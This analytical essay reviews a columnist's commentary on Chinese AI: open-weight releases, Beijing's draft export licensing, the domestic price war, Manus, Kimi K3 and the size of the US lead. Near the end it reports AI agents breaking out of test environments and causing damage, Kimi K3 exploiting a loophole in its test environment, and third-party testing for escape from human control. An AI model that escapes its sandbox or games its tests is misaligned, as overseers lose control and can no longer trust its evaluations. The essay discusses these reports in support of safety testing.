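The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* offers a better defence of her position. It asks whether restricting access to one company's model controls a dangerous ability or only determines who can use it easily. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, closing a model mostly inconveniences defenders. That argument works for a model that is no better than its rivals, but not for the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, because attackers can't get that ability elsewhere until other models catch up.

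### DeepSeek's next release

The April column called DeepSeek's next release the real test of whether China's openness would last. DeepSeek released V4 later that month and again published the weights. Other labs were also releasing open models, and White's *Eight Days in China* counted five major open releases around the week of 20 April.

Alibaba's retreat from open weights may also have been less complete than it looked. In August the consultancy Enodo Economics, in *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race*, listed Alibaba's new Qwen3.8-Max among the open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observed that people had predicted since R1 that Chinese labs would be forced to stop releasing open weights, but the releases had continued.

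### Beijing's proposed export controls

By then the Chinese government posed the greater threat to openness. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) took such reports as a sign that China was choosing to guard its best technology rather than spread it.

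On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies could not export technologies listed as prohibited, such as software that generates malicious code by itself, and would need a licence to export those listed as restricted. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a model would need a licence if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export.

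The ranking test matters most for efficient labs like DeepSeek. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Its 671 billion total parameters are a third of the size limit. Yet R1, which was built on V3, ranked third overall in Chatbot Arena within days of its release. A model like R1 could therefore need a licence because of its ranking, however little computation its training took.

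The draft treats the ways of offering a restricted model abroad differently:

| How a company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website or hosted service | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the company's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation overseas | Licence needed |
| Publication of new open weights | Automatic licence |
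| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

The commerce ministry told reporters that automatic licensing would let companies export more or less as soon as they file (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). It described the changes as routine and said it wanted to encourage open-source AI.

Thorbecke responded on 23 October with a column that ran in The Straits Times as *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). Its summary line reads that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can". She wrote that the proposal had raised fears that Beijing would withdraw tools many people had come to depend on, and that a cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry.

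The licensing rules support her reading. Publishing the weights of a leading model would become an export that needs the state's permission, even if the state always grants it. To end these releases, officials would only have to stop granting licences automatically. They could not recall weights that are already public, so foreign users would keep their current models but get no new ones. The hosted services would remain, but they would be a poor substitute for a company that chose open weights to keep its data at home or to customise its model.

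Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. One part has been in force since 16 October, requiring companies to register before they export any technology on the draft list. Registration is not a licence, but it lets officials know what is about to leave the country. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 weights were publicly available by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The next day MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models.

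## Other Chinese labs and the size of the US lead

DeepSeek's success drew more companies into a Chinese market that was already crowded. In June 2025 Thorbecke thought these companies might do each other more harm than Washington could. She also followed how far the best of them trailed the leading American labs, and by October 2026 she was arguing that the gap was small enough for China to run into the same safety failures soon.

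### A price war with few paying customers

In her June column, which the Taipei Times printed, Thorbecke compared AI with food delivery and electric cars, two Chinese markets that rivals crowded into, cutting prices until many of them failed. AI start-ups had plenty of funding, but nobody had worked out how to get Chinese consumers to pay. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that China's top ten chatbots had together earned about $1 million from Apple's app store in a year, while ChatGPT had earned $669 million. Most of the $1 million came from Baidu's Ernie Bot, which had stopped charging in March.

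Companies had registered more than 3,700 generative AI tools with the Chinese government by April 2025, and regulators were approving 250 to 300 more each month. At that pace the total would double in 12 to 15 months. Thorbecke thought the start-ups known as the Little Dragons, including MiniMax, were in more danger than Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, which had the resources to wait. A former senior official had just predicted more than 100 DeepSeek-like breakthroughs, but Thorbecke thought China was just as likely to produce a hundred "zombie chatbots".

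Her app-store figures understate what the Chinese labs earn. They count only what people pay inside iPhone apps, while most phones in China run Android and the labs also sell access to businesses. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) at about $2 billion in August 2026, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. That ratio is roughly fifty to one, compared with 669 to one in her figures. The two comparisons cover different companies and different kinds of income, so they can't show how fast the Chinese labs have grown, but even the smaller gap supports her worry about money.

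Investors were more optimistic about the start-ups than Thorbecke was. MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by late April their shares were trading 370% and 700% above the offer price, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion during the year. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes Hong Kong listing* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that the company was also considering a listing there. But Huxiu found that investors were already valuing the Chinese labs more highly, relative to revenue, than their American peers. The investment has kept the start-ups in business, but it doesn't show that they can support themselves.

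Prices kept falling, and in May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent. It now has to sell four times as much to earn the same revenue. According to *AI竞赛，争与不争* (2026), a commentary in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek wanted a "reasonable" return and set its hosted service's prices to recover its costs in ten months. If so, DeepSeek's prices are low because its models are cheap to run, and a less efficient rival could match them only by losing money.

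Running a model cheaply doesn't pay for building the next one, though. Liang also hoped to spend DeepSeek's first outside funding, about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), within six months. At August's rate, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu together would take in about $1 billion over six months.

Events in 2026 make it harder to accept that Chinese labs threaten each other more than US chip curbs do. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, its servers couldn't handle the demand and it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. DeepSeek had earlier restricted access to V4 Pro because it was short of chips. Neither lab was struggling to attract customers, though low prices still hurt them by leaving them less money to buy or rent computing power.

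The crowding may even help China as a whole. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading labs with a changing group of dozens in China. Moonshot, DeepSeek and then Moonshot again released China's most closely watched models between November 2025 and July 2026. A price war that ruins several start-ups could therefore leave the country's position almost unchanged. Gul's argument is consistent with Thorbecke's in June, which was about the companies rather than the country.

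### Manus tries to leave China

Thorbecke had mentioned foreign markets as a way out of the price war, since consumers there were more willing to pay. In July 2025 she wrote about Manus, a company that tried this. Manus had become famous that spring for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. It moved its headquarters and three co-founders to Singapore. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, reportedly cut all its jobs in China, and it blocked Chinese users from its website.

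In *Manus AI’s ‘De-China’ Playbook Is a Trap* (2025), she argued that Chinese technology companies had to choose between their home market and growth abroad, and that hiding their origins almost never worked. TikTok had presented itself as American and Singaporean, but Congress passed a law ordering its parent company to sell it. When the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, other investors accused the firm of funding an enemy. Thorbecke saw more than a hint of xenophobia in the accusation. She wanted rules on data and AI agents that would apply to every company, and she thought the US should welcome founders like those of Manus.

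Meta agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion in December 2025, and Chinese regulators then opened an investigation. By late March they had barred two of the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, and in April the country's main planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to undo the deal, according to Asia Times (2026). Manus announced the split on 11 August and warned that some users might lose their data, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). By September it was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

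Thorbecke was right that Manus could not shake off its Chinese origins, but she expected most of the trouble to come from Washington. She gave one sentence to the risk of a backlash in China. An American company was willing to buy Manus, but Beijing stopped the sale. Her advice that the US should attract such founders is therefore harder to follow than it seemed in 2025, because China can stop them from leaving.

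### Kimi K2 Thinking and the calm of November 2025

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, in early November 2025. It ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score, and it beat OpenAI on one test of agents. Markets barely moved, and in *Are DeepSeek moments now the new normal?* (2025), Thorbecke asked whether a cheap model that matched the best in the world could still shock anyone.

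Nathan Lambert had raised the same question in Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* in July, when Moonshot released an earlier version of the model. In November, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he added that many Chinese companies had roughly caught up with the best open models in only six months. Those models are easier to match than the best closed American ones.

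Thorbecke quoted Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, who thought investors had accepted that Chinese labs could match the frontier at lower cost. Investors may instead have stayed calm about K2 Thinking because they had learned from Nvidia's recovery after January that a cheap Chinese model need not reduce demand for chips. In that case, they could have ignored the model without having any opinion of how good it was.

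Thorbecke herself was cautious about the ranking, saying that benchmarks alone had become a poor way to judge models. A rank also doesn't show how far apart models are, since the second-best may be a week or a year behind the best. She cited a reported training cost of $4.6 million. If that figure covers only the final run, it leaves out the same kinds of costs as DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

### How far behind was V4?

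DeepSeek's V4 also drew a muted response when it came out on 24 April 2026. Trivium China judged in *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) that it clearly trailed the leading American models and might not even beat its Chinese rivals. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told Deccan Herald that V4 had followed "a rather predictable path", because other developers had by then explored similar ways of saving computing power.

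A month later Thorbecke (2026), in *DeepSeek Is Running Three AI Races at Once*, wrote that the muted reaction made sense on the surface. She cited a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, which found that V4 Pro might be the most capable Chinese model so far but trailed the best American ones by about eight months on tasks including reasoning and mathematics. The gap was widening. DeepSeek estimated the lag at three to six months in its own paper, though ChinaTalk thought it felt longer.

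An evaluator measures a Chinese model's lag in months by finding when an American model first reached the same score. For a model released in late April 2026, a lag of eight months means it was about as good as the best American models of late August 2025. A lag of three to six months would put it level with those of late October 2025 to late January 2026.

The result depends heavily on the tests. Suppose V4 scores 80% on a public mathematics test three months after an American model first did, and 40% on a private reasoning test nine months after an American model first did. Its average lag then depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator includes. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, and the questions often leak into its training data. A lab that reports mainly scores on public tests will therefore tend to look closer to the frontier than it is.

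The estimated lag also depends on which US models are used for comparison. DeepSeek said V4 Pro fell short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were already available to customers. A comparison with Anthropic's Mythos, announced the same month, could have produced a longer estimate.

Both estimates come from interested parties, since DeepSeek sells V4 and CAISI belongs to a government that wants America to lead. CAISI's estimate is still the better guide to V4's general ability, because DeepSeek didn't set the test. It also suggests that DeepSeek had lost ground since R1, which came out less than two months after the full version of OpenAI's o1 and matched it in mathematics. But the comparison between R1 and o1 rested on a few public tests, so DeepSeek may have lost less ground than it seems.

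Some customers cared less about V4's lag than about its price. One assessment from the Council on Foreign Relations called the size of the gap the wrong question, because V4 cost at most a quarter as much as its American competitors and the contest over who uses the technology was more important. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in March, had made a related argument that Chinese companies were competing on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into physical machines, while American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing human-level AI. Chan's categories differ from the "three AI races" in Thorbecke's title.

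Estimates like these also go out of date quickly. At the end of July, DeepSeek updated V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model, keeping the same architecture but adding more fine-tuning. The updated model overtook V4 Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

### Kimi K3 and the gap in late 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights within eleven days. The company said K3 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 overall, according to ChinaTechNews' *What Does the Latest Development from China's Moonshot AI Mean for Competitors?* (2026).

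K3 caused far more alarm than K2 Thinking or V4. Liu (2026) reported in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that it revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, although analysts still expected demand for computing to rise. Reports soon followed that Washington was considering a crackdown on Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken US export controls by developing K3 on Nvidia chips.

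In November Thorbecke had asked about models that were both excellent and cheap, and K3 fits only half of that description. A very good Chinese model could still cause a shock, but K3 was hardly made cheaply, since Moonshot raised billions of dollars that year. Huxiu describes it as a heavy bet on large-scale pre-training, in place of Moonshot's earlier reliance on distillation and reinforcement learning. If K3 came close to the frontier because Moonshot spent more, it gives investors less reason to doubt the value of spending than R1 seemed to in January 2025.

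Thorbecke's own column on K3, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), was mostly about the politics. She saw Silicon Valley's revolt against the proposed crackdown as a significant shift. She repeated her February 2025 point that a ban wouldn't stop developers abroad, this time with much of the American industry on her side. In a passage that ChinaTechNews reprinted, she added that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage the fragile talks with Beijing on AI safety.

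Moonshot's performance claim calls for some caution because the company picked both the models and the tests for the comparison. Chinese officials presented K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, but some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced, according to Li (2026) in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3*. If the claim is accurate, K3 was less than three months behind Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's customers were still using Opus 4.7 in late April (China AI Dispatch, *The Week the Race Happened*).

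In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still behind the best American ones, probably by more than the three months that Moonshot's claim implies but less than twelve. This range covers only models the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is larger, by an amount that outsiders can't measure.

### What she infers from a small gap

Thorbecke took an early interest in warnings from inside Chinese labs. In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (November 2025), she wrote about Chen Deli, a DeepSeek representative who had spoken publicly of AI's "dangerous" effects on society. She thought the warning deserved attention because DeepSeek rarely says anything in public and Beijing had spent years trying to suppress the subject.

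Thorbecke made her main argument about risk in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, published on 6 October 2026. By then, American agents had broken out of test environments and caused damage elsewhere. She reasoned that if agents behave this way as they become more capable and independent, and Chinese labs are only months behind, Chinese agents will soon do the same. China is also putting significantly more resources into agents, in a market with nearly 1,000 large language models. She had some evidence that this behaviour had already started. An American security company found that Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its test environment, and a DeepSeek paper that Liang co-wrote called the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy".

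Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried Americans, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel them. Thorbecke thought speeding up was wrong for both countries. Her position is more consistent, because a company that expects more capable AI to be hazardous has a reason to prepare before building it.

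Americans who want to go faster can also cite the small gap. If China is eight months behind, an eight-month pause would use up the lead. Thorbecke answered that China already has burdensome AI regulations, so American lawmakers can't use China as an excuse to do nothing. This reply is weaker than the rest of her case because many of China's rules control what a chatbot may say about politics, and a lab can obey them while building ever more capable agents.

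She made a better reply on 1 December in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), which listed recent actions by Chinese companies. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included tests by outsiders, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of a newer Kimi model.

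One analysis found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6%, or about 31, of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Many of the 857 were presumably small models that carried little risk, so the share may overstate how careless the leading labs were. Thorbecke said the new measures were probably not enough.

She expected more from self-interest than from treaties. The Communist Party wants control and has little reason to tolerate machines that threaten it, while American companies can't sell products too dangerous to release. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), she had asked only that each government learn what the other fears and how it is responding, and that both keep safety talks separate from their trade disputes.

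At their September summit, the US and Chinese governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Thorbecke doubted it would be enough. Such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and in 2023 Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an existing crisis line during the dispute over a Chinese balloon. She therefore wanted companies and researchers to exchange information about risks directly.

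The labs have good reasons to withhold details of their failures. A detailed account can reveal how a company built its agent, and American labs already accuse Chinese ones of stealing their models' abilities. But researchers can do part of the work without a treaty or the labs' cooperation. The American company that found K3's loophole was testing a Chinese model, and a safety lab in Shanghai has tested five leading open-weight models for early signs of a loss of human control. Outsiders can't examine unreleased American models in the same way, however, and those models reportedly worry employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.
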